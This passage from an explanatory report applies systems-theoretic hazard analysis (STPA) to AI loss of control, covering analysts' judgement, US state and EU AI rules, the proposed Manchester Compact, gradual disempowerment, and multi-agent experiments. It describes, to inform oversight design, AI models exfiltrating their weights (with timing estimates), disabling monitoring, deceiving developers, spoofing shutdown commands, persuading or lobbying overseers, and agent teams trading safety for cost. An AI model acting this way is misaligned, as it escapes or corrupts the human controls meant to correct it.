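- people, inside or outside the system, who try to undermine its controls

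Some of what the paper sets aside appears in it as a cause of failure. For example, the first cause in its table is that regulators have imposed inadequate safety constraints or none, because AI is developing faster than regulation. Barrett and colleagues add that governments and developers may be unable to agree on constraints because they disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The agency could learn that its rules are inadequate, but to find out who should write better rules and what might stop them, an analyst would have to include the regulator in the system.

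### How much depends on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts with the same sources would plausibly have produced a different control structure and different hazards. Choosing the losses, drawing the boundary, deciding who counts as a controller and grouping the scenarios all take judgement. They regard this as normal for such methods, which cannot remove judgement but are meant to make it open to inspection.

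Comparing Mylius's analysis with that of Carlucci and colleagues gives some idea of how much such analyses can differ. Both concern an AI agent that does research inside a company, but Mylius starts from 18 hazards and Carlucci and colleagues start from eight. The hazards that Mylius prints are things the agent might do, such as sending confidential data outside the company, while most of Carlucci and colleagues' hazards are weaknesses in the company's oversight. A developer using Mylius's list would mainly write constraints for its AI, but one using the other list would also write many for itself. The two studies had somewhat different aims, so not all of the contrast is due to the analysts' judgement.

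Even a single link in the analysis can be debatable. Carlucci and colleagues connect the late order to stop the agent with H-4, the mismatch between safeguards and capabilities. Another analyst might connect it with H-6, because the AI worked faster than its overseers could respond. The first reading might lead a company to upgrade its monitoring, and the second might lead it to slow the agent down.

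Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested how well analysts perform with a similar method in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*. They compared participants' results with an analysis that two of the researchers had prepared and other experts had reviewed. Individual participants did poorly, but their pooled results were much better. Experts also thought that some of the apparent false alarms might be real risks. If so, the experts' analysis was incomplete, and a low score did not always mean that a participant was wrong.

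*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared STPA, FRAM and two other methods on an imaginary workplace. STPA came closest to the benchmark overall. But a different person applied each method, so STPA may have done best partly because the person applying it was the most skilled.

Pooling could also be useful when some of the analysts are AI models. Carlucci and colleagues used language models to generate and group their loss scenarios, and warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA, and had it analyse its own design. They tested whether it would identify eight principles for governing such tools, such as keeping a record of every request to a model. It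 identified all eight when run with a pair of advanced models, but only three with a weaker pair.

Tetteh and colleagues also found that analyses can seem to disagree more than they do. An early version of their tool reported complete disagreement between models that had simply given the same controllers different names. When they later compared entries by wording, they found 43 to 61 percentage points fewer matches than when they compared them by meaning. Anyone comparing two analyses therefore has to check whether they describe the same hazard in different words before concluding that they found different hazards.

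Pooling analysts' findings helps less if they all start with the same boundary. Ten analysts at one developer, given the same documents and the same six losses, would probably find more hazards than one analyst. But if they are told to stop at the company's edge, they are all likely to miss that a ministry can no longer work without the company's model. Including someone from the ministry would help more than adding an eleventh analyst from the company.

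## Analysing AI hazards at the level of the sector, the state and between states

To cover the ministry, its regulator or a rival developer, an analyst has to draw the boundary around more than one organisation. Oliver Sourbut did this kind of risk modelling at the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024. Sourbut's 2026 essay, which takes its title from Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*, adapts for AI Leveson's general diagram, which has layers from the legislature to the workplace.

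### Thinking up the chain

Sourbut's diagram has an AI agent and its user at the bottom. A research and development process produces the agent, and a deployment and monitoring system controls it in use. Company leadership oversees both, and society oversees the company through regulators, courts, insurers and public associations. Sourbut admits that the diagram is drastically simplified, but an analyst can add detail to any box that needs it. The box for society probably needs the most, because a court and an insurer have different powers and learn about problems in different ways.

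The essay's main advice is to "think up the chain". The analyst starts with the AI in use and the people who monitor and maintain it, then moves up to its designers, their managers, and the boards, regulators and courts above them. For the ministry that lets a model settle benefit claims, the chain might start with the staff who check the model's decisions and run up through the supplier and the officials who signed the contract to the legislature that sets the ministry's budget. Sourbut would also include public debate, through which a society works out what is happening to it.

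At each level, the analyst asks what the controller can sense, whether it understands what it senses, how it decides and how it can act. A company that deploys an agent monitors it mainly through logs, so it loses track of the agent if someone falsifies the logs or if a copy of the agent runs where no logs exist. A regulator might receive accurate logs but have too few staff to interpret them, or lobbyists might influence its decisions. The public might understand a danger but have no effective way to act on it.

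Sourbut regards loss of control as a series of breaches rather than one decisive moment, partly because a capable AI could interfere with its overseers at any level. A breach could be an escape from a laboratory, a court ruling, or a failure to pass a law in time. An analysis limited to the company would probably include only the escape.

Analysts can tell from the advice which direction to go but not where to stop, and Sourbut says that choosing which systems to include is an art. They can use Leveson's boundary rule to stop at the highest level where somebody has authority to change a relevant control, which for the ministry is the legislature. The essay does not describe what the institute's own modelling found, so it explains the approach without showing how well it works.

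### A welfare tool in a Dutch city

STPA has had at least a small test in city government. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, applied it to software that a Dutch city uses to help decide who qualifies for welfare benefits. The software, Avola, turns welfare law into rules and recommends a decision, and a caseworker has the final say. Avola is much simpler than a general-purpose model, but it has the same place in government as the model in the gradual scenario.

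The city publishes a register of its algorithms, which lists 18 in use and two retired. The researchers wanted to know how much of the control structure an outsider could reconstruct from the register. They drafted a map, mostly from Avola's entry, and asked six people to correct it: two city employees, two from a municipal ombudsman's office and two from civil society organisations.

Each group filled in different parts of the map. The city employees knew the levels above them. The aldermen had commissioned both Avola and the register, and relied on risk assessments when deciding whether to approve such systems. They answered to the city council, which had the interior ministry and parliament above it. The civil society staff added places to complain, such as the data protection authority and the courts, and asked who held Avola's developer to account. The ombudsman's staff added the least,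 though one of them observed that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was the only human connection on the map.

The researchers then did the rest of the STPA themselves and followed one wrongful refusal up through the levels:

1. Avola uses out-of-date personal records and recommends a refusal. The caseworker trusts it because it supposedly just applies the law.
2. The claimant complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city does not track error rates, so nobody may notice if the same mistake affects many people.
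3. The claimant turns to the ombudsman, who asks how the city tested the software. The city's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights mentions legal tests but does not describe them.
4. A civil society organisation considers going to court but cannot get the technical evidence it would need.

The register recorded only that the city had carried out the rights assessment. When the city let the researchers read the assessment, they found no evidence of rights violations. But the form had a question about how the city measured errors, and the answer given was that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them.

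The four steps are hypothetical, and the study does not show that Avola has wrongly refused anyone. The researchers also left out Avola's developers and the claimants. Some of their entries stretch STPA's terms, such as counting opaque decision logic as a system hazard, when Leveson and Thomas would probably treat it as a possible cause of one. Still, de Troya and colleagues clearly illustrate how a higher level depends on what lower levels disclose. A national official who relied on the register would know that the assessment existed, but not that it contained no error figures.

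### Four sets of rules as control loops

National and state governments face the same problem with AI developers, and several have recently passed laws that require developers to disclose more. The main American texts are *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53; the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315. The details of SB 315 below come from the engrossed bill, which preceded the version the governor signed in July 2026.

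All three cover developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk, and follow it. The table also includes the EU's voluntary code of practice.

| Controller | Control action | Feedback | Deadline | Gap |
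|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Require a framework; seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | 15 days for incidents; usually every three months for summaries | No set response to a report |
| New York, from January 2027: an office in the Department of Financial Services, and the attorney general | Require a framework; seek fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California, plus a statement of who owns the developer | 72 hours for incidents | No protection for whistleblowers |
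| Illinois: emergency management agency and attorney general | As in New York, plus a compulsory independent audit | Incident reports, risk summaries and audit reports | 72 hours for incidents; yearly audits from January 2028 | The audit covers compliance, not whether the framework is strong enough |
| EU: AI Office | Hold signatories to the code's rules on assessing and reducing risk | A report on each model; reports of serious incidents | Before the model goes on the market; two or five days for some incidents | Unclear criteria for reporting |

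California's 24-hour limit for reporting imminent threats also applies in New York and Illinois.

In Sourbut's terms, these rules help most with sensing. But the American laws define reportable incidents narrowly. Loss of control of a model, or the theft or escape of its weights, is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Developers must also report any harm that results from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The only category that requires no harm covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

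In the abrupt scenario, the developer would therefore not have to report the copying of the weights by itself until somebody was hurt. It might have to report that the model had disabled the monitoring software, but only if the model had used deception and the episode showed a large enough increase in catastrophic risk. The same question may have arisen in July 2026, when, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* (2026), an OpenAI model broke out of containment and hacked another company. If the model injured nobody and did limited damage, the duty to report under California's definition would depend on whether it had deceived OpenAI and whether the incident showed a large enough increase in that risk.

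California's legislators could have used the wider definition in SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which also covers theft or escape of model weights that damages property. The EU code may be wider still. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which an escaping model could plausibly cause. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* finds that the code leaves the criteria for reporting unclear. Legal summaries also differ on when the two-day deadline applies. BCLP applies it to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, while ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) requires only a serious one. The difference matters because it may not be clear by the second day of a power cut whether the disruption is irreversible.

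The rules also provide little information about models that companies use only internally. The American laws require a developer to publish a report on a model when it makes the model available to others, and the EU code requires one before the model goes on the market. In the abrupt scenario, the model escapes some weeks before release. The regular summaries of risk from internal use could help, but they are due only every three months, and a company could adopt a model and lose control of it between two summaries. California lets the developer choose a different schedule if it is reasonable, whereas New York's office must agree to the change.

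Once a report arrives, the agency has to understand it and respond. The California and New York laws require officials to review incident reports but do not set a deadline or specify what should follow. Walkerton's regulator received warnings but accepted the utility's assurances. New York and Illinois will at least have dedicated funding, because they charge large developers for the cost of administering the law. The FDA had a similar arrangement with drug companies when it was slow to act on Vioxx, though a compulsory charge does not necessarily make a regulator lenient.

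The American agencies have few ways to act, and none of the three texts lets them order a developer to stop using a dangerous model. For a company just above the revenue threshold, California's largest fine would be 0.2% of a year's revenue. In New York, a large developer that operates without filing the ownership statement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of its unpaid charges. The EU has stronger powers under Article 93 of the AI Act, where the European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that refuses.

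The states also mainly enforce standards that developers set for themselves. A company can be fined for breaking its own framework, but it decides what the framework requires and can weaken it if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

In the earlier analysis of a single company, some control actions had no named owner. Illinois has the best answer to this problem. Its engrossed bill requires auditors to assess whether the developer has designated and empowered senior staff to carry out its framework. Auditors can see material that the public versions leave out, and their fee cannot depend on the result. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires such audits. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor some reason to be lenient.

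Other developers will learn of incidents slowly, because all three states keep individual reports out of public records and publish anonymised information only once a year. Publication begins in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. A company with the same weakness as a competitor might hear about the competitor's incident a year late, without the useful details.

Three regulators need not cause the kind of conflict that led to the Überlingen collision. A developer that reports to California as quickly as New York requires will satisfy both states. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes the three laws as building a state-driven national standard. Federal rules could complicate this. California may let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of its own, even if that rule does not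 require reports to go to California. New York's law allows the same but requires developers to send the state a copy.

None of the American laws covers the gradual scenario. They define catastrophic risk as risk from a single incident, which leaves out a country's growing dependence on AI. They also exclude risks from the federal government's lawful activities, so a federal agency could hand its decisions to AI without creating a catastrophic risk under these laws.

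### One hazard at four levels

The example below is original to this report. It takes H-4, the hazard that safeguards do not match a model's capabilities, from the study by Carlucci and colleagues and restates it for one company, the sector, a state and a group of states.

| Level | Hazard | Controller | Constraint | Unsafe control action | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | The company runs a model that is too capable for its safeguards | The executive who approves internal use | No model receives new permissions until staff have tested the safeguards against it | The executive keeps extending a temporary approval while tests are unfinished | Test results after every upgrade |
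| Sector | A dangerous capability is available from at least one company without adequate safeguards | A regulator of AI developers | The same capability requires the same minimum safeguards at every company | The regulator raises the standard for the leading company but not for those just behind it | Prompt details of near misses at all companies |
| State | Essential services depend on models whose failure the country's defences and back-up arrangements cannot handle | Ministers, using powers from the legislature | Every essential service can run for a week without AI | Ministers order the withdrawal of a model before the services that use it have a back-up | A list of which services depend on which models |
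| Group of states | One state hosts a model whose safeguards are too weak to protect the others | None yet; a treaty body could become one | Each state maintains safeguards that the others can check | The treaty body waits for every member to agree before announcing a breach | Verified information about models in other countries |

Widening the boundary changes the type of hazard. Within a company, staff can remove the hazard by improving the monitoring or restricting the model. Neither would be enough for the state, because even a closely monitored model can fail, and hospitals would then need another way to work. The country could therefore remain in danger even if every developer satisfied the company-level constraint. Good back-up arrangements could keep a country fairly safe when a model fails, even if the model's developer had neglected its safeguards.

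Ministers take an unsafe control action when they stop a model too soon, whereas the company's executive does so by letting one run for too long. An order to stop a misaligned model would protect people if the model were in a laboratory, but could harm them if it were paying their benefits. Ministers therefore need to know which services depend on the model before they give the order. An algorithm register like the Dutch city's could supply some of that information if it also recorded whether each service could run without the algorithm.

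Each level's guarantee depends partly on the levels above it, as in the pacemaker example. The company might claim:

> If nobody steals the model and no competitor releases an equally capable one without safeguards, our safeguards keep dangerous actors from gaining this capability.

The company can protect its servers against ordinary thieves, but the sector's regulator is responsible for the second assumption. The regulator can set standards for companies in its jurisdiction, but it must assume that foreign developers will do something similar. Only other states, or a body acting for them, could enforce this. Nobody does so at present, so the state should plan for the assumption to be false. It could prepare hospitals and banks for attacks that use the capability.

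To hold every company to the same standard, a sector regulator must also be able to compare what their models can do. SB 53 leaves each large developer to define its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so two companies could test similar models, reach different conclusions and both comply. A common set of tests would help, although developers might then train their models to do well on those tests without making them any safer.

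### Leakage across the boundary

Even when the boundary is wider, people can move their activities outside it. The economist Charles Goodhart called this the boundary problem in finance. Effective regulation usually makes the regulated business less profitable, so customers and investors tend to move to similar businesses that the rules do not cover. If regulators restrict bank lending, for example, borrowers may turn to other lenders, and the risk to the economy may remain with fewer people monitoring it.

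The easiest way to avoid controls on AI may be to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Suppose a regulator makes developers monitor how banks use their models and cut off dangerous uses. A bank that finds this inconvenient could run an open-weight model on its own computers, where the developer cannot see or stop what the bank does with it.

How tempting that is depends on how good the alternatives are. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a longer lag for cybersecurity. The general figure is more relevant to a bank choosing a model for loan decisions, while the cybersecurity figure is more relevant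 to a hospital worried about attacks.

The lag gives the state a limited time to prepare. If closed models have effective safeguards and open-weight copies do not, then:

> time exposed = time needed to prepare − lag

Suppose hospitals need 12 months after the release of a closed model to secure their networks against the attacks it makes possible. If open models catch up in six to seven months, the hospitals would be exposed for five to six months. If cyber capabilities spread as quickly as general ones, the hospitals would be exposed for nine months. They could shorten this by starting before the release, but only if the developer or a regulator warned them, and annual anonymised reports would come too late to do that.

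These figures do not show that regulation is driving customers to open-weight models. Companies published such models before the American laws existed, and for their own reasons. The lag measures how soon a substitute appears, not how many people switch to it because of a rule. To find Goodhart's effect, researchers would have to compare customers' behaviour before and after a rule came into force, or in places with and without it.

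The American laws already close some loopholes. A developer cannot get below the revenue threshold by splitting itself into subsidiaries, because the laws count the revenue of affiliated companies together. It must also count the computing power it uses to modify a model after the original training run. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may become dangerous later and require new legislation. It requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to change the definitions of frontier models and developers, though the legislature would have to act on the advice. If open-weight models trail closed models by three months, they could match the closed models that existed at one review about nine months before the next.

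The laws have a less obvious gap for smaller frontier developers. All three require these developers to report critical incidents, but the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. A small company may comply anyway, perhaps to protect its reputation. If it does not, the law that imposes the constraint gives the regulator no penalty to enforce it.

States can sometimes deal with leakage by regulating the user instead of the developer. New York's law applies to models operating in the state, so it might cover a foreign model that a New York bank had downloaded, but the state could have trouble collecting a fine from a developer overseas. A banking regulator could require the bank to have trained loan officers and a working back-up, whichever model it uses. Some lending might then move to companies that are not banks, so the regulator would need authority over them as well.

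This solution suits the gradual scenario, in which the users are known institutions. It does much less against a criminal group that downloads a model, or a foreign government that trains its own. Against these, a state has to rely on its defences and whatever agreements it can reach with other states.

### Would the Manchester Compact be a controller?

Britain has proposed one such agreement. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

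Disclosure and independent checks would mainly supply feedback, but a controller also needs constraints to impose. A commitment to human oversight could become a constraint if the members agreed what it required, such as being able to withdraw any model from essential services within a set time. As proposed, though, the compact would be only a forum, because it has no body to decide whether a state has broken its commitments and no agreed response if one has.

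It could become more than that without the powers of a world government. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization settled which instruction pilots should follow, though it operates no aircraft itself. Members of the compact could have a similar body judge breaches and could agree on consequences in advance, such as refusing to sell advanced chips to a state that refuses inspections. The largest AI powers might reject such terms, and an agreement without those states would leave out many of the models that matter most.

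A forum can still be useful. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* came out of one, and it includes assessing the risk of losing control among its priorities. It can guide researchers without giving anyone authority over a developer. The Manchester talks could go further by agreeing on what counts as an incident, so that all countries have the same rule on whether an escape that injures nobody must be reported.

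The members would also have to let their officials share the information across borders. SB 53 allows California's officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's officials may send reports to "other governmental entities", which may or may not include foreign ones. Unless governments settle this, the British government could still be waiting, even under a compact on disclosure, for information that an American regulator already had.

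Britain also has to decide whether to start with national or international rules. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reported that Burnham wanted international principles to come before a dedicated British AI bill. That could produce more consistent laws. But a compact with no enforcement powers would take effect only through national laws. If governments put off those laws until they have a compact, national and international regulation will each depend on the other. California, New York and Illinois avoided this by legislating first and leaving room in their laws for any later federal rules.

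## Cases with no controller, and AI that acts on its controllers

A nested control structure can fail even if every level has clear duties and good reporting. Each hazard also needs a controller that the AI can't change, that acts in time, and that isn't causing the hazard itself. Writers on loss of control have described scenarios that break each of these conditions.

### A process that nobody directs

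*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the gradual scenario. It starts with the reasons economies, cultures and states serve people. They do so partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also do so because none of them has ever been able to work without people, and Kulveit and colleagues think this reason matters more, though it is less visible.

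| | Why it has needed people | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Workers receive about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% | AI does the work, wages fall, and businesses earn less by making what people need |
| Culture | Ideas spread only through people, so ideas that ruined a community tended to disappear with it | AI systems write, select and pass on ideas, including ones that harm people |
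| State | Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate | Taxes on AI profits fund the state, and AI does the work of officials and police |

Nobody has to plan any of this. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose business to one that doesn't, even when each AI system does exactly what its owner asked. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend some of the money on lobbying, which spreads the problem from the economy to politics. Even a sensible remedy may move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports people who no longer earn wages, they rely for their income on a government that no longer depends on their taxes.

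Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts decisive risks, in which one overwhelming event causes catastrophe, with accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms build up past a critical threshold. In a passage that Kulveit and colleagues quote, a triggering event then causes an irreversible collapse. This fits STPA's definition of a hazard quite well, since the weakened society is the hazard and the trigger, perhaps a cyberattack or a failed harvest, is the worst-case environmental condition. Kulveit and colleagues describe a version that needs no trigger, which makes it harder to tell the hazard from the loss.

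Andrew Critch's essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* explains why stopping one participant may not help. In its main story, companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that refuse fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until they need no people and use up resources that people need to survive. Critch then retells the story with engineers replaced before managers, or with banks that automate themselves instead of losing their customers. Each version ends the same way because competition keeps pushing in that direction. Critch compares such a process to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up.

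Competition acts here as a kind of controller, because a company that slows down loses customers until it speeds up again. In one of Critch's versions, governments face the same pressure, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. Adding another layer of control may therefore achieve little if it faces that pressure too. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also finds no single agent or defining event behind gradual loss of control, and concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen downstream, in how society takes up AI and makes sure people can meet their needs.

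However, a process can have a controller even if nobody directs it. Nobody directs an epidemic, but health authorities can vaccinate people and close schools. Critch suggests reducing competitive pressure to a tolerable level and creating more cooperative ways for companies to deal with one another, as well as giving the AI systems suitable goals. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, recommends looking at the structure of the whole market, including monopolies, unions and the chance that companies will capture their regulator. Legislators and competition authorities already have some control over these things. For example, if every bank has to keep trained loan officers, doing so doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to domestic rivals.

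Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements that would give such controllers feedback, such as AI's share of GDP and the proportion of major company decisions made mostly by AI. They also suggest mandatory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies gain more by evading costlier rules. They think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

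*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the scenarios by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption. This is a good reason to treat the scenarios as conditional, but a weaker reason not to analyse them, since STPA does not require a forecast. The more serious difficulty is that few controllers stand outside the process. For example, a legislature can relieve the pressure on banks only if its members can resist similar pressure from companies and from competing countries.

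### Experiments with teams of AI agents

Two research groups have tested, on a small scale, what happens when no agent looks after the whole. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied AI agents that work for different people but share something scarce. They used up to five models and 77 scenarios, and usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario. In one arrangement a single agent served everybody. In another, each person had their own agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The results for the model Claude Opus 5 were:

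| What the agents shared | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| A deadline for releasing software | Value of the released changes, compared with the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

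In a fourth setting, where personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured one person's special request about twice as often as the teams did.

Some agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10% as the teams sharing the computing budget grew from four members to sixteen. Other agents had the necessary information and did not use it. In the clinic's harder scenarios, the facts about a patient arrived over several calls. For 80% of the urgent patients whom the Opus 5 team failed to book in time, at least one agent knew everything relevant by the end. Walkerton's officials had a similar problem.

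The remedy depended on the setting. Clearer instructions raised the clinic team's success from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts. Letting only a lead agent check out produced a good order in 47% of the reruns, hardly better than the 46% from rerunning them unchanged. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages raised the share to 73%. The group already had an agent able to place the order, but that agent was acting without feedback.

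*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that do share a goal. It compared one agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it could not do both. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. At $4,000 per treatment and $500 per discharge, the average cost would be at least $1,445.

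Each agent or team therefore had to choose between safety and cost, and the teams generally chose less safety. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and no more than about 5 for the remaining two. A developer could not have predicted from these results the gaps on another task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, where Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the others had gaps of 12 to 17.

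Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams kept to their own parts of the software. They tested the whole system less often, noticed harm less often and were less likely to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the average gap, although the link was much weaker in the news task.

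Telling every programmer they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not close the sepsis gap, and neither did having the agents review one another's work. Naming a safety lead with authority to change any file helped some models more than others. The most reliable remedy was a safety lead combined with a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements. Walkerton's officials might also have benefited from a clear requirement and one person with the authority to enforce it.

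Unlike a society, these teams contained no people, companies that could go bankrupt or officials who wanted to be re-elected. The researchers stood outside each team and could appoint a lead whenever they liked. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that such a lead will not always be available in systems that arise on their own. A country should not necessarily copy the arrangement that scored best, in which one agent served everybody, because the political equivalent would be a central planner with enormous power. The experiments still show that good behaviour by each agent is not enough to produce a good result for the group, and that a better structure can improve the result without a better model.

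### AI that changes its own controllers

Analysts who use nested control structures usually assume that the controlled process cannot change the controller's goals, powers or judgement. A reactor, for instance, cannot persuade an inspector to leave it running.

The assumption was never quite true of organisations. Leveson's general diagram includes lobbying among the inputs a legislature receives from the levels below it, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades influencing laws and public attitudes. Barrett and colleagues note that analysts have applied STPA to companies in which one chief executive controls thousands of people who together know far more than the executive does. They add that AI may be a different kind of problem because of its speed and because it could deceive on a larger scale.

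Sourbut argues that capable AI could act on any level of the hierarchy above it, either because somebody directs it to or because it is misaligned. It could lobby legislators, flood public debate with propaganda, or trick the person supervising it. Barrett and colleagues describe a more technical route, in which a model manipulates identity checks so that a genuine shutdown command appears to come from an impostor.

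Automated research could weaken oversight without any deception. Sourbut points out that a laboratory with fewer human researchers has fewer potential whistleblowers, and that a small group is easier to corrupt or coerce than a large one. Such automation has already begun. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, which found that Anthropic's AI capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence of the cause.

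An analyst can respond by redrawing the boundary so that the controllers become part of what somebody else controls. Improper influence over them is then a hazard like any other. Carlucci and colleagues did this inside one company with H-7, the hazard that an AI influences the tests and monitoring tools by which the company judges it. Similar hazards exist at other levels:

| Influence | Hazard | Constraint | Who could impose it |
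|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Legislators writing AI rules get nearly all their technical advice from AI companies or their models | They must also hear from advisers with no stake in the result | The legislature, through its own procedures |
| Persuasion | The only official who can order a model's shutdown relies on that model for advice about it | A second official, who does not use the model, can also order the shutdown | The head of the agency |
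| Automated research | A model writes the tests that decide whether its successor is safe | People or unrelated models must check the tests | The developer's board |

The AI might influence the people in the last column too, but no controller has to be immune to influence. It may be enough that the AI cannot mislead all the controllers in the same way at the same time, so adding somebody to supervise them could do more than postpone the problem. A court, a regulator and a newspaper are harder to fool together if they have different sources of advice than if they all use the same AI assistant. Sourbut hopes that AI could help, for example through assistants that protect their users from manipulation and tools that trace what other AI systems have done. Overseers would need a way to check such tools without relying on the model they suspect.

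Persuasion can also affect the analysis before anyone draws a boundary, by changing what people count as a loss. If AI systems gradually convinced people that humans need not be in charge, stakeholders would stop listing the end of human control as a loss, and a competent analyst would find nothing wrong. People sometimes change their minds for good reasons, so the analyst cannot treat every change of opinion as damage. A legislature could write down the losses it recognises now and require a long public debate before removing any of them. That would guard against sudden manipulation, but probably not against a shift in values over a generation.

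### Controllers that act too late

Even an independent and determined controller is of little use if it is too slow. To prevent a loss after a hazard has arisen, it must satisfy this condition:

> time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time from hazard to irreversible loss

Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte, and the developer's network can send 10 gigabits per second to the outside world. The model could copy itself out in about 13 minutes, so a human reviewer who first sees the case after 30 minutes would be too late. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, copying takes about 22 hours, and the same reviewer would have more than 21 hours left to stop it. The limit meets the condition by slowing the escape, even though the reviewer reacts no faster.

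Delays tend to grow towards the top of a nested structure, because a regulator may learn of a problem only after the company has noticed, investigated and reported it. Companies therefore need to deal with the fastest hazards themselves, using controls authorised in advance. Barrett and colleagues say that when feedback arrives too quickly for people to respond, controllers may have to act on predictions, which may be poor for a complex AI. An automatic shutdown avoids some of this difficulty, but false alarms can trigger it.

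Higher levels mostly have a different problem, which is that their rules go out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR study, measured the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that AI can complete half the time. They expressed length as the time a skilled person would need. It was about an hour in March 2025 and had reached as much as 27 hours by November 2026, and it now doubles about every 3.6 months. If that continues, a delay of *t* months allows task length to grow by this factor:

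> growth during the delay = 2^(t / 3.6)

| Control | Delay | Growth in task length during the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Human review of a suspicious case inside a company | About 30 minutes | Almost none |
| Legal report of a serious incident | 3 to 15 days | 2% to 10% |
| New technical standard | 3 years, for example | About 1,000-fold |

The table suggests that a standard written for today's models may apply to very different ones by the time it takes effect. But the doubling time does not measure how quickly a disaster unfolds, so a company's 30-minute review looks excellent in the table even though it would be too slow to catch the 13-minute escape.

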